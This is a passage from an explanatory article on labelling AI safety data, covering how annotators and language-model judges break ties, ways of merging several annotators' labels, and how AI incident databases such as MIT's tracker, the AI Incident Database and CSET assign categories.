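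The numbers also show why forced-choice independence matters. Suppose half of the undecided annotators always pick "harmful" and the other half never do, so β is 0.5 and the share of "harmful" labels is 55 per cent. The first half then leave, and their replacements understand the replies in the same way but never pick "harmful" when undecided. β drops to 0 and the share drops to 40 per cent. Anyone tracking the count would see an apparent fall in harm of more than a quarter, although neither the replies nor the annotators' understanding of them had changed.

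Instructions and incentives can move β too. For three of their rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues used instructions warning annotators that an automatic detector estimates their accuracy and that they may be disqualified if the estimate is too low. An undecided annotator who reads this warning has a good reason to pick the label the majority seems likely to pick. If most annotators do this, β moves towards 0 or 1 and an ambiguous item can look clear.

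### When humans and models break ties differently

A language model that must select one category, as the models behind the MIT tracker had to, needs a way to break ties, which may differ from the one people use. Suppose that, for the earlier reply with the split of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, a judge system's answers over many runs have the same mix of response sets as the human annotators'. If the humans have a β of 0.2 and the model a β of 0.8, 46 per cent of the human labels and 64 per cent of the model's labels are "harmful", so the majority labels are opposite. An evaluator would count this as a model error, even though the model and the humans had the same mix of response sets.

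The reverse can happen as well, and it may be more dangerous because nobody would notice. Here is an example adapted from one by Guerdan and colleagues, with two judge systems:

| | Only "harmful" | Only "not harmful" | Both | Undecided pick | Pick "harmful" | Would tick "harmful" | Would tick "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40% | 50% | 10% | Not harmful | 40% | 50% | 60% |
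| Judge A | 40% | 50% | 10% | Harmful | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge B | 0% | 60% | 40% | Harmful | 40% | 40% | 100% |

An evaluator who compares picks would choose judge B, because its picks match the humans' perfectly. But judge B never treats the reply as clearly harmful, while 40 per cent of the humans do. Judge A has exactly the same response sets as the humans and looks worse only because it breaks ties differently.

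Correcting agreement for chance does not solve this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluates 21 judge systems and criticises the usual practice of validating judges by uncorrected exact-match agreement. But kappa and alpha calculated from the same single labels cannot distinguish annotators who view the reply differently from annotators who only break a tie differently.

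### How much worse the chosen judge performs

Guerdan and colleagues ran experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judge systems selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected using response sets.

A preprint of the paper, with eight models, describes the set-up in detail. The tasks included deciding whether online comments were toxic, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether summaries were fluent and factually consistent. Guerdan and colleagues ran each model ten times per item to estimate its answers under two prompts, one requiring a single option and one asking for every option that could reasonably apply. They then ranked the models by their agreement with human raters, using several kinds of metric:

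- Hit rate, Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa, and Krippendorff's alpha compare one gold label per item.
- KL divergence and similar metrics compare the full distributions of picks.
- The metric they recommend takes the share of human raters and the share of the judge's answers that include each option, and squares the difference.

They checked each ranking against two practical uses. In content filtering, a good judge suppresses the same outputs as human raters would. In prevalence estimation, it gives the same estimate as human raters of how common a category is, such as toxic outputs. The success rate of red-teaming attacks is a prevalence estimate, so a badly chosen judge can make a model look safer or more dangerous than human raters would find it.

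On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh of eight by agreement on single labels. When the researchers used response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with human decisions. Both models are now out of date, so the ranking is of little interest. On the fluency task, choosing the judge that scored best on one version of KL divergence added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

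These figures depend on assumptions about the human raters. The existing datasets held only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to reconstruct the raters' response sets. They assumed that a certain share of the people who picked the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, and that people who picked the positive option would not have accepted the negative one. In the example with 40, 30 and 30 per cent and a β of 0.5, the share would be one third, because 15 of the 45 per cent who picked "not harmful" were undecided. The researchers tried a range of shares taken from the judge systems' own behaviour, but real annotators may be more or less undecided than those shares imply.

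The researchers also deliberately chose toxicity comments on which human agreement was low, between 0.2 and 0.5 on their measure. An ordinary stream of comments contains many that are obviously fine, so tie-breaking matters much less there. The 31 per cent is therefore best understood as the largest loss the researchers found under plausible assumptions, not as an estimate of what a typical evaluator loses.

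The researchers did observe directly that judge systems break ties differently from one another. On the fluency task, the share of negative picks for which a positive option was also reasonable ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across models. Judges that differ this much cannot all break ties the way people do, whatever that way turns out to be. These differences can distort a ranking even if the human raters have no doubts. When the researchers assumed that every human pick was the rater's only reasonable option, forced-choice metrics still sometimes selected the wrong judge, because the judges' single labels left out other options they considered reasonable.

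The researchers also ran simulations with 50 artificial judges. All the metrics selected judges about equally well when undecided humans and judges leaned the same way, but the metrics based on gold labels did badly when they leaned in opposite directions. An evaluator with good evidence that a judge and the human raters lean the same way can probably keep using forced choices.

Evaluators who have only forced-choice data can at least compare the full distributions of picks. In the preprint, one version of KL divergence did almost as well as the response-set metric until the assumed share of concealed positive options reached about 0.2 to 0.3. But KL divergence depends on which distribution serves as the reference, and the preprint recommends one direction in the main text and favours the other in an appendix caption. Evaluators should test both before relying on either.

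Language models also often rate the same item differently from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this inconsistency in models used as judges. If a model labels a reply harmful in six runs out of ten, the split may reflect two reasonable answers, or it may be noise. Guerdan and colleagues' simulations assume that judges make no errors, so they treat all such variation as part of the judge's view. Asking the model for every reasonable option helps a little, since a model that selects both in nearly every run is more likely to have a stable response set than one that alternates between them.

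### Asking for every reasonable label

The most direct remedy is to ask annotators for their response sets. Their answers give Eθ*, which still contains mistakes but does not depend on how annotators break ties. People who use the data later can then decide how to treat undecided cases. A company filtering messages to children might suppress anything that many annotators think could be harmful. A company deciding whether to ban a customer might count only the annotators who see no innocent explanation.

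The wording of the question matters, especially for types of harm, because several can apply at once. A reply cannot be both harmful and not harmful under one interpretation of the rules, so an annotator who ticks both must see more than one interpretation. But the cloned-voice scam is both fraud and impersonation under a single interpretation. If the instruction only says to tick everything that applies, "fraud, impersonation" could mean that both harms occurred or that the annotator can't tell which category the codebook intends. A team can separate these meanings by asking which harms occurred and then, separately, which of those answers are doubtful.

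Teams that already have thousands of forced choices don't have to start again. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking some annotators both questions about a small sample and using their answers to correct the rest. Suppose a team does this for replies like the one in the example and finds that a third of those who picked "not harmful" would also have ticked "harmful". If 55 per cent of annotators picked "harmful" for another reply, the team adds a third of the remaining 45 per cent and estimates that 70 per cent would have ticked "harmful".

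That correction works only if undecided annotators made about the same share of the picks for both replies. If the annotators had all been certain but disagreed about the second reply, the right figure would be 55 per cent, and the correction would have added 15 points for doubt that did not exist. In the preprint, a sample of one or two hundred paired answers (it gives both numbers) was enough to select judges almost as well as complete response sets did. But the researchers held the share of undecided annotators behind each kind of pick constant across all items in a task when they reconstructed the human response sets, so the test could not show what happens when that share varies. A team using this method should sample both easy and contested items and check whether the share is similar in each.

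### Adding "maybe"

For a yes-or-no question, an evaluator can get the same information by adding a "maybe" option and instructing annotators to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Each of the three response sets then has its own label. The reply in the example would get 40 per cent "harmful", 30 per cent "not harmful" and 30 per cent "maybe", and no annotator would have to pick between two reasonable answers. Annotators still give one label each, so the categories stay exclusive.

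An "unsure" option needs a definition. In the toxicity data that Guerdan and colleagues used, the human raters' lowest option combined "no" and "unsure", so raters who couldn't decide gave the same label as raters who saw nothing wrong. The judge systems' prompt instead offered "not toxic" and didn't mention being unsure. Some of the apparent disagreement between humans and judges may come from this difference. If "unsure" is undefined, annotators could also use it when a fact is missing, as with the unknown safeguard in the cloned-voice case. Missing facts need a separate option.

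A team could also keep two options and write a tie-breaking rule, such as "if both are reasonable, choose 'harmful'". If annotators follow the rule, β is 1 and the share of "harmful" labels equals the share of annotators who consider that label reasonable, which is 70 per cent in the example. That may be enough for a team with one fixed use for the labels, but a later user with a different purpose cannot undo the rule, because the number of undecided annotators remains unknown.

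Annotators may choose "maybe" to avoid thinking. Guerdan and colleagues did not collect answers from people who had this option, so their experiments do not measure how often this would happen. Their model does allow a rough comparison between the error this would cause and the error from offering only two options. Suppose that a fifth of the annotators with a firm view choose "maybe" to avoid thinking. The labels become 32 per cent "harmful", 24 per cent "not harmful" and 44 per cent "maybe". An analyst would conclude that 76 per cent consider "harmful" reasonable, when the true figure is 70 per cent. With two options and a β of 0.5, an analyst who took the picks at face value would have put the figure at 55 per cent. Half of the annotators with a firm view would have to misuse "maybe" to cause an error that large.

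The comparison is less favourable if β is close to 1, because the forced choices are then nearly right for this purpose. Overuse of "maybe" also does more harm to anyone who wants to know how contested an item is, since 44 per cent "maybe" makes the reply look much more ambiguous than it is. A team can check for overuse by including some items that experts consider unambiguous. An annotator who often answers "maybe" to those is probably saving effort. Capping the number of "maybe" answers would be a poor fix, because annotators who reached the cap would have to break ties again.

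The extra work for annotators is a more serious objection when there are many categories. Guerdan and colleagues expect that ticking all reasonable options could be easier than forced choice on a yes-or-no question, because the annotator doesn't have to choose between two reasonable answers, but slower with a long list, because each option needs its own decision. Long lists also require more ratings per item. In one of their datasets, annotators rated summaries from 1 to 5, which allows 31 different response sets. Each summary had only eight human ratings, too few to estimate how common each set was, so they reduced the scale to two options. The five harm categories in the invented incident scheme also allow 31 sets, and a single "maybe" would not record which categories the annotator had in mind.

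Fuller answers can save money by reducing the number of ratings needed. In the simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well for selecting judges as three ratings per item on a task that left ties to the annotator. The real saving may be smaller, because simulated annotators don't get tired or misunderstand "maybe". A response set is especially useful for an incident database with one editor per case. Such a database cannot collect a distribution of views, but a response set at least records the editor's alternatives and takes only a few more clicks.

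Adding a third option may also make language models worse judges. *LLMs Judging LLMs*, a paper on ranking models by the scores that other models give them, offers a formal argument for the common belief that judge systems work better with two score levels than with more. The argument may not apply here, because it concerns rankings and because "maybe" with a fixed meaning is not quite another score level. An evaluator worried about this can instead ask the model two yes-or-no questions: whether "harmful" is a reasonable label for the reply, and whether "not harmful" is. Two yeses mean the same as "maybe", and the model never chooses among more than two answers.

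## How several annotators' labels become one

A team that asks five people to label the same item usually wants one final label. It can count votes, have the annotators talk until they agree, send disputes to an expert, or estimate whose labels deserve more weight. These methods assume different things about the true answer.

| Method | Input | Rule | Output | Assumption about the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
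| Majority vote | One label per annotator | The most common label wins | One label, or a tie | One answer is right, and annotators pick it more often than any other |
| Discussion | Labels and the reasons for them | Annotators talk until they agree | One label | One answer is right, and the better argument will win |
| Expert adjudication | Disputed items | An expert decides | One label | One answer is right, and the expert can recognise it |
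| Dawid-Skene model | Labels from several annotators on many items | Estimate each annotator's error rates and weight the labels to match | A probability for each category, of which teams usually keep only the highest | Each item has one hidden true category, and annotators err independently |

### Counting votes

The mathematical case for majority vote is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are right more often than not and vote independently, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be right. On a yes-or-no question, five annotators who are each right 70 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority about 84 per cent of the time, and nine about 90 per cent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the theorem to language models.

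Combining several annotators' labels helps because individual annotators are often careless. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. If four of five annotators read an item properly, a slip by the fifth rarely changes the result.

The cost is that the stored label is the same however close the vote was. Shannon entropy measures how spread out the votes are:

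H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of votes for category i. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone agrees and 1 bit if the votes split evenly between two categories. The last column below gives the chance that five new annotators would produce the opposite majority if the wider pool splits in the same proportions.

| Fraud–impersonation votes | Entropy | Stored label | Chance of the opposite majority |
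|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 bits | Fraud | 0% |
| 4–1 | 0.72 bits | Fraud | 6% |
| 3–2 | 0.97 bits | Fraud | 32% |

The cloned-voice scam, with three votes for fraud and one each for impersonation and misinformation, has an entropy of 1.37 bits and gets the same label. Five votes give only a rough estimate of how the whole pool of annotators would vote. A pool that splits 60 to 40 will produce five identical votes about 9 per cent of the time, so even a unanimous item may be contested.

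Ties need a further rule. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a project on detecting manipulation in conversations, had five reviewers label each dialogue and kept every label that tied for first place. It presents this as a way to retain all relevant labels, but the rule keeps a label chosen by two reviewers when the votes split 2–2–1 and drops it when they split 3–2.

### Discussion and adjudication

Discussion can use information that a vote ignores. If only one of five annotators notices a sentence saying that the scammers bypassed a safeguard, the other four can reread the article and change their labels, whereas a vote would overrule the one careful reader. But discussion also favours whoever is most senior or most stubborn, and the agreed label doesn't record why the others gave way. (The pilot of the MIT AI Incident Tracker also used consensus labels.)

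Many projects combine methods. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher decided the cases they could not resolve. At a later stage, three workers voted, and the senior researcher settled the 152 of 3,600 items on which all three differed. The researcher also reviewed 57 questions that had passed one check and failed another, removed 21, and kept 36 with a "cross-category" flag. The flag takes almost no space and shows later users that the question may fit more than one category.

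If a team adjudicates only disputed items, it will miss mistakes that every annotator made. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a paper on when a safety system should intervene, describes a partial remedy. Two annotators agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 labels, or 85.5 per cent. The adjudicators received the 4,032 disagreements, plus 932 items on which the annotators had agreed but a separate model's assessment differed.

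Adjudicators can settle disagreements without overwriting the original labels. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, three annotators labelled each item. They were unanimous on 165 items, split two to one on 67, and gave three different labels on 11. Reviewers settled the unresolved cases but stored their decisions separately from the annotators' labels, so later users can still see which items the annotators disagreed on.

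Adjudication can also help a team learn why annotators disagreed. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on errors in AI-written medical answers, used two kinds of adjudication. Medical experts applied their professional judgement, and fact-checkers compared the answer with authoritative publications. In both, adjudicators looked for errors themselves before reading the earlier comments, which presumably made them less likely to defer to the first reader. Fact-checking works well for a dispute about a drug dose, but it can't settle whether the cloned-voice scam was mainly fraud or mainly impersonation.

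### Estimating who makes which mistakes

Majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where nobody had the true answer against which to check the entries. Their model gives every annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that annotator reports each category when each category is the true one. The probability that an item's true category is c is then proportional to:

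μ_c × π₁[c, y₁] × π₂[c, y₂] × …

μ_c is the overall share of items in category c, and πᵣ[c, yᵣ] is the probability that annotator r gives the label yᵣ when the truth is c.

Suppose half of all replies are harmful, two annotators are right 90 per cent of the time, and three are right 60 per cent of the time. The two better annotators label a reply "harmful" and the other three label it "not harmful". The weight for "harmful" is 0.5 × 0.9² × 0.4³ = 0.0259, and the weight for "not harmful" is 0.5 × 0.1² × 0.6³ = 0.0011. The model therefore gives "harmful" a probability of 96 per cent, although a majority vote would have produced "not harmful".

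Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the procedure estimates them along with the labels. A common version starts by treating the majority labels as true and counting how often each annotator departs from them. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each category for every item, then uses the new probabilities to recalculate the rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says the model simplifies reality but has been a "workhorse" of crowdsourcing.

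The 96 per cent is only meaningful if the reply has one true label. Xu and Jurgens point out that models of this type attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous items. Suppose a minority of annotators consistently considers impersonation the main harm in voice-cloning scams. The model will probably infer that these annotators mistake fraud for impersonation, and discount their labels on every later scam. It would treat annotators who had misread the codebook the same way.

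The independence assumption is also a problem, especially when the annotators are language models. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) defines independence to mean that, once the true label is fixed, one annotator's answer carries no information about another's. But language models used as judges share training data and often belong to the same families, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes, so they may well make the same mistakes.

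Kohli measured how much this matters with nine models from seven families. The models answered questions about what one text implies about another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators per item. The number of effectively independent votes among k judges is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ̄ was 0.391, so nine judges supplied only 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items, when independent judges with the same error patterns should have reached about 94 per cent. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent. Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11 per cent of the gap on any dataset, even with access to the correct answers.

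Some of those shared errors may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the human annotators. Either way, nine matching labels from language models are much weaker evidence than nine from independent annotators. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, their label differed from the human majority's about 9 per cent of the time.

### Applying a policy or reporting a view

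Whether a merged label makes sense depends on the annotators' task. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a written policy whether or not they agree with it. In descriptive annotation, they report their own view.

They tested the difference by having 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in three groups of 20.

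| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.) The third group was told to apply criteria, but its members agreed no more than people who gave their personal opinion, and they disagreed about much the same posts. A team that hands out a one-paragraph definition may think its annotators are applying a policy when they are mostly giving opinions.

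Merging labels suits prescriptive annotation well. Two customers who send the same message should get the same decision whichever moderator reads it, and a company can't partly apply its policy to an account. If the guidelines settle the case, a dissenting vote is a mistake and outvoting it improves the data. People can also read a written policy and object to a particular rule, which they can't do with the unstated preferences of five annotators.

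A team should look at the votes before discarding them. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement among annotators applying a policy as a sign that either the annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. If the guidelines have a gap, majority vote still produces a label, so the gap goes unfixed.

Descriptive annotation has no single correct answer for a majority vote to find. Suppose 20 per cent of users find a type of joke threatening. If a team draws five annotators at random for each joke, "threatening" will win only about 6 per cent of the time. The merged data will show almost all of these jokes as non-threatening, although a fifth of users find each one threatening. If that fifth consists largely of the people the jokes are about, merging mainly discards their judgments. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, goes further and calls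 majority vote a primary site of demographic discrimination. That seems right when somebody later uses opinion surveys as ground truth, but too sweeping when annotators apply a clear policy as written.

A dataset that keeps every vote can still be a poor survey of opinion. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens or hundreds of annotators from the relevant population to represent that population's views on one item.

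### A crowd and its experts

The DICES dataset has enough votes per item to show the disagreement a majority label hides. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 raters in the United States each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 safety questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" counted as a vote that the conversation was unsafe. A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label.

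The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label in 34 per cent of the conversations. Only the expert considered the conversation unsafe in 30 per cent, and only the crowd did in 4 per cent.

The experts write the guidelines for raters, so their labels are closer to applications of a policy, while Aroyo and colleagues recruited the crowd for its variety of views. The disagreement between the two groups therefore doesn't show that the crowd was wrong a third of the time. It also depends on the threshold for labelling a conversation unsafe. About 33 per cent of the crowd's ratings were "unsafe", but a conversation that 45 per cent of raters consider unsafe still gets the majority label "safe". Only a team with all the votes could lower the threshold to, say, 30 per cent and see how many of the experts' unsafe cases it recovers and how many false alarms it adds. The 34 per cent also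 comes from provocative conversations that the researchers selected to include many unsafe ones, so it is a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

The order of merging can also change the result. Suppose three of ten raters find harmful content in a reply, three others find misinformation, and four find nothing wrong. Six of the ten consider the reply unsafe, so the majority label is unsafe. But if the team takes a majority vote on each type of harm separately, no type gets more than three votes, and the record contains an unsafe reply with no type of harm.

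The DICES researchers also reduced carelessness without a vote, by removing 19 raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Because these checks are based on how raters worked, not how often they dissented, they are less likely to remove someone for an unusual opinion. Aroyo and colleagues still say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise.

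### Experts who disagree with one another

Expert adjudication is less attractive if the outcome depends on which expert a team hires. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then each scored every reply alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

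Agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists' ratings differed from their shared mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicide and 0.46 points for replies about attention-deficit disorder.

The experts agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply stated the limits of an AI system (Krippendorff's alpha = −0.203). Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while expert A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. In interviews, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More generally, A looked first for direct harm, expert B asked whether the reply would encourage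 somebody to seek help, and C emphasised cultural context.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that adjudication would force one expert to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy, and that an average score reflects nobody's judgement. The second point is convincing, because a reply that expert A scores 4 and expert C scores 2 averages 3, which neither thinks it deserves.

The first point is weaker for the boundaries score, which a team could replace with two yes-or-no questions: whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, and whether it recommends professional help. A and C would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about whether the reminder should be compulsory, but that decision belongs to whoever writes the policy and would no longer have to be mixed into a rating.

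With only three raters, the study also can't show whether the disagreement came from clinical frameworks or personal strictness. Alpha counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement, so it would be negative even if C were simply a harsher marker on boundaries. No expert rated the same reply twice, so each expert's consistency is unknown. The interviews are the best evidence that the differences were principled, although people can also construct a principle afterwards to explain their scores. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement exists and call for replication with other panels.

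### Separating error, unclear policy and values

Interviewing every annotator is expensive. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to infer the reasons for disagreement from the labels alone. They first compared five language models on part of BeaverTails, a safety dataset of user prompts and model replies. Pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20 per cent of the samples, even when both models came from the same family.

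Their method has three steps:

1. Software marks which of several hundred concepts, such as "ammunition", are present in each text.
2. For each annotator, a simple model learns which concepts or combinations of concepts lead to an "unsafe" label. It assumes that a text is safe unless a rule applies.
3. The researchers compare the rules and look for ones that only some annotators seem to follow.

In a test with known differences, one copy of GPT-4o was told to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The learned rules correctly differed on weapons and drugs.

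They then applied the method to the human raters in DICES and sorted the disagreements into three kinds. Some raters labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's last reply. The researchers count this as an operational failure. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute this to unclear policy, because the guidelines didn't cover these cases. Finally, some differences were demographic. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject, millennial raters were more likely than older ones to find the reply unsafe. The researchers treat this as a difference in values.

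The software finds the differing rules, but a person still has to decide what kind of disagreement each one represents. A rater who marks down a friendly reply to a hateful user may have misunderstood the task, or may believe that friendliness in that situation is harmful. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear policy and differing values are often hard to tell apart. Because the method learns from final labels, it also can't distinguish a different policy from a different way of breaking ties.

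The method is also limited by the accuracy of the learned and-or rules, which reproduced between 71 and 83 per cent of the language models' labels on BeaverTails. The 17 to 29 per cent they missed is at least as much as most pairs of models disagreed, so a difference between two sets of rules could easily come from imperfect fitting. The method is probably most useful for producing a short list of suspected causes, which a team can then check by asking a few annotators or rewriting an instruction.

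### Rankings when the uncertainty stays in

Evaluators often merge labels because they want to rank AI systems, and a ranking doesn't require a single label for each item. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, start from a Dawid-Skene type of model but keep all the probabilities. If an answer has a 55 per cent chance of being correct, a 35 per cent chance of being partly correct and a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, it earns 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.725 points. Under a single label it would earn a full point. A system's score is the average over its answers. (Engineers can train classifiers on such distributions too.)

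The largest benefit appeared on MT-Bench, where 65 annotators judged answers from six chatbots and were unanimous on only 16.6 per cent of them. The researchers repeatedly dropped some annotators at random and recalculated the ranking. The standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.259 places with majority vote, 0.223 with ordinary Dawid-Skene and 0.197 with the new method, which retains the probabilities. With all the annotators included, however, majority vote and the new method ranked the chatbots in the same order. The scores did change, with one chatbot's rising from 0.478 to 0.622.

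On two other datasets, one of abusive messages to chatbots and one of factual summaries, the methods produced equally stable rankings. Each dataset included only two systems, so few rankings were possible. On a medical dataset with only two annotators and 39 answers, keeping the probabilities made the ranking slightly less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.587 places compared with 0.503 for majority vote.

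In simulations, majority vote ranked pairs of systems correctly at least 98.8 per cent of the time, even when 40 per cent of the annotators were adversarial. Bonagiri and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that their method consistently has lower error than majority vote. With three labels per item, a common number in practice, their method's mean squared error was 0.0057, compared with 0.0048 for majority vote.

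An evaluator who only wants to find the best of several clearly different systems can therefore often use majority vote. Keeping the probabilities helps more if annotators disagree a lot and there are enough labels to estimate their error rates. The probabilities still don't preserve different views of what a good answer is, because the model assumes each answer has one hidden level of correctness. Given the three psychiatrists' scores for boundaries, the model would attribute the gap between A and C to different error rates.

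## How AI incident databases assign categories

An entry in the AI Incident Database can have several tags for the people harmed but only one label for its domain of risk. Different people designed these two fields and wrote different rules for them. Most incident databases mix single-label and multi-label fields, so a user needs to know which fields allow only one label and what annotators do when more than one fits.

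### MIT's repository and tracker

The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks that researchers collected from published documents, not events that happened, but MIT's Incident Tracker applies the same categories to incidents. The repository has two taxonomies. The first covers causes, with separate fields for the responsible entity (human or AI), the intent and the timing. The second sorts risks into seven domains, each divided into subdomains.

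The causal and domain taxonomies handle overlap differently. MIT's *Repository Updates* (2024) explains that a risk spanning several causal levels, such as one that arises both before and after deployment, goes under "Other". A risk relevant to several domains, such as AI-generated disinformation, goes to the most appropriate one. Users can therefore find some overlaps in the causal fields, mixed with unspecified cases, but they can't find any in the domain field. Since the repository's second version, one person has coded each update and taken unclear cases to the core team, so nobody can measure agreement between coders on the cases that seemed clear.

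For the Tracker, a language model assigns these categories to cases from the AI Incident Database. The database's *MIT* page lists the results for 988 incidents, each with one value per causal field. Only 8 incidents are labelled "Other" on entity, 8 on timing and 12 on intent. These shares, about 1 per cent each, seem very low, since many incidents involve both a person's decision and a system's output. In the cloned-voice scam, for example, the scammers planned the fraud and a voice model produced the minister's voice. The counts don't show whether most incidents have a clear main cause or the language model tends to choose a definite category over "Other".

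Some of MIT's categories are broad enough to avoid a difficult choice. The subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation includes impersonating someone for illegitimate financial benefit, so the cloned-voice scam fits without a choice between fraud and impersonation. But the same subdomain includes AI-assisted plagiarism and humiliating sexual images, and its total doesn't show how many incidents of each kind there were. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident taxonomies can be exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative.

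The Tracker does allow several harms in one place, its severity ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tool rates severity separately for ten types of harm, including financial loss, privacy infringement and toxic or malicious content. The investors' losses and the fake recording could each receive a rating. The tool also stores a short justification for every classification, and a confidence rating for each incident based on whether the reports contained enough information. This confidence rating helps identify thinly reported cases, but it covers the whole incident, so it can't show that in the cloned-voice case the financial loss is certain while the existence of a safeguard is unknown.

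### The AI Incident Database's own fields

Most of the fields that the database's editors fill in themselves accept several values. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pair a specific tag with a reusable class, for example "Waymo LLC" with "Automated driving system developers". They also describe misuse, failure and security as three lenses on an incident that are not mutually exclusive. If an attacker talks a support chatbot into handing over someone's account, an analyst could reasonably apply all three.

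Editors still face some forced choices. They must file each source as either an "incident" or an "issue", meaning a hazard without a qualifying event, and they must give each incident a single date. Atherton and McGregor prefer the date of the harmful event, followed by the date when harm first occurred. If neither is available, editors may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of the main source. Dates in the database can therefore refer to different kinds of events. Editors can explain a non-obvious choice in a free-text note, but anyone who downloads only the date column will not see it.

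The editors also avoid "Unknown" tags, which Atherton and McGregor consider uninformative and liable to distort counts. If the sources don't establish even what kind of developer was involved, the editors leave the field blank. This keeps the search pages tidy, but readers can't easily tell whether a blank means that the answer is unknown or that nobody has gone back to complete an old record. The rules don't require editors to research missing system tags every time they update a record.

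The AI Incident Database relies on outside groups to contribute, and remain responsible for, the taxonomies it uses to categorize harms and causes. Its *List of taxonomies* has three: MIT's, CSET's and one called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF). According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database hosts several because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. No taxonomy covers every incident. When Paeth and colleagues counted, 214 of the more than 750 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels.

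### CSET's "maybe"

CSET splits harm into many separate questions. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists them, including whether tangible harm occurred, whether the incident harmed anyone's rights, and whether it involved detrimental content such as deepfakes or misinformation. Each question takes one answer, but a "yes" to one doesn't rule out a "yes" to another. If an incident involved both investor losses and a fake recording, an annotator could record both without deciding which mattered more.

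Many questions also accept "maybe". On discrimination, annotators should answer "yes" only if there is clear evidence, and "unsure" if accounts conflict. This is better than forcing a yes or no, but "maybe" can mean different things. When the question is whether the system was deployed or sold, "maybe" can mean that the reports don't contain enough information. When the question is whether an AI system was involved at all, the annotator may know how the software worked but need a clearer definition of AI to decide whether a set of expert rules counts. Annotators can explain their answers in free-text notes, and CSET requires an explanation if they leave the level of harm unclear.

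In the CSET field for a system's area of application, annotators should pick the principal area when possible but may select several. A single entry could mean that only one area applied, or that the annotator chose the principal area and left out the others.

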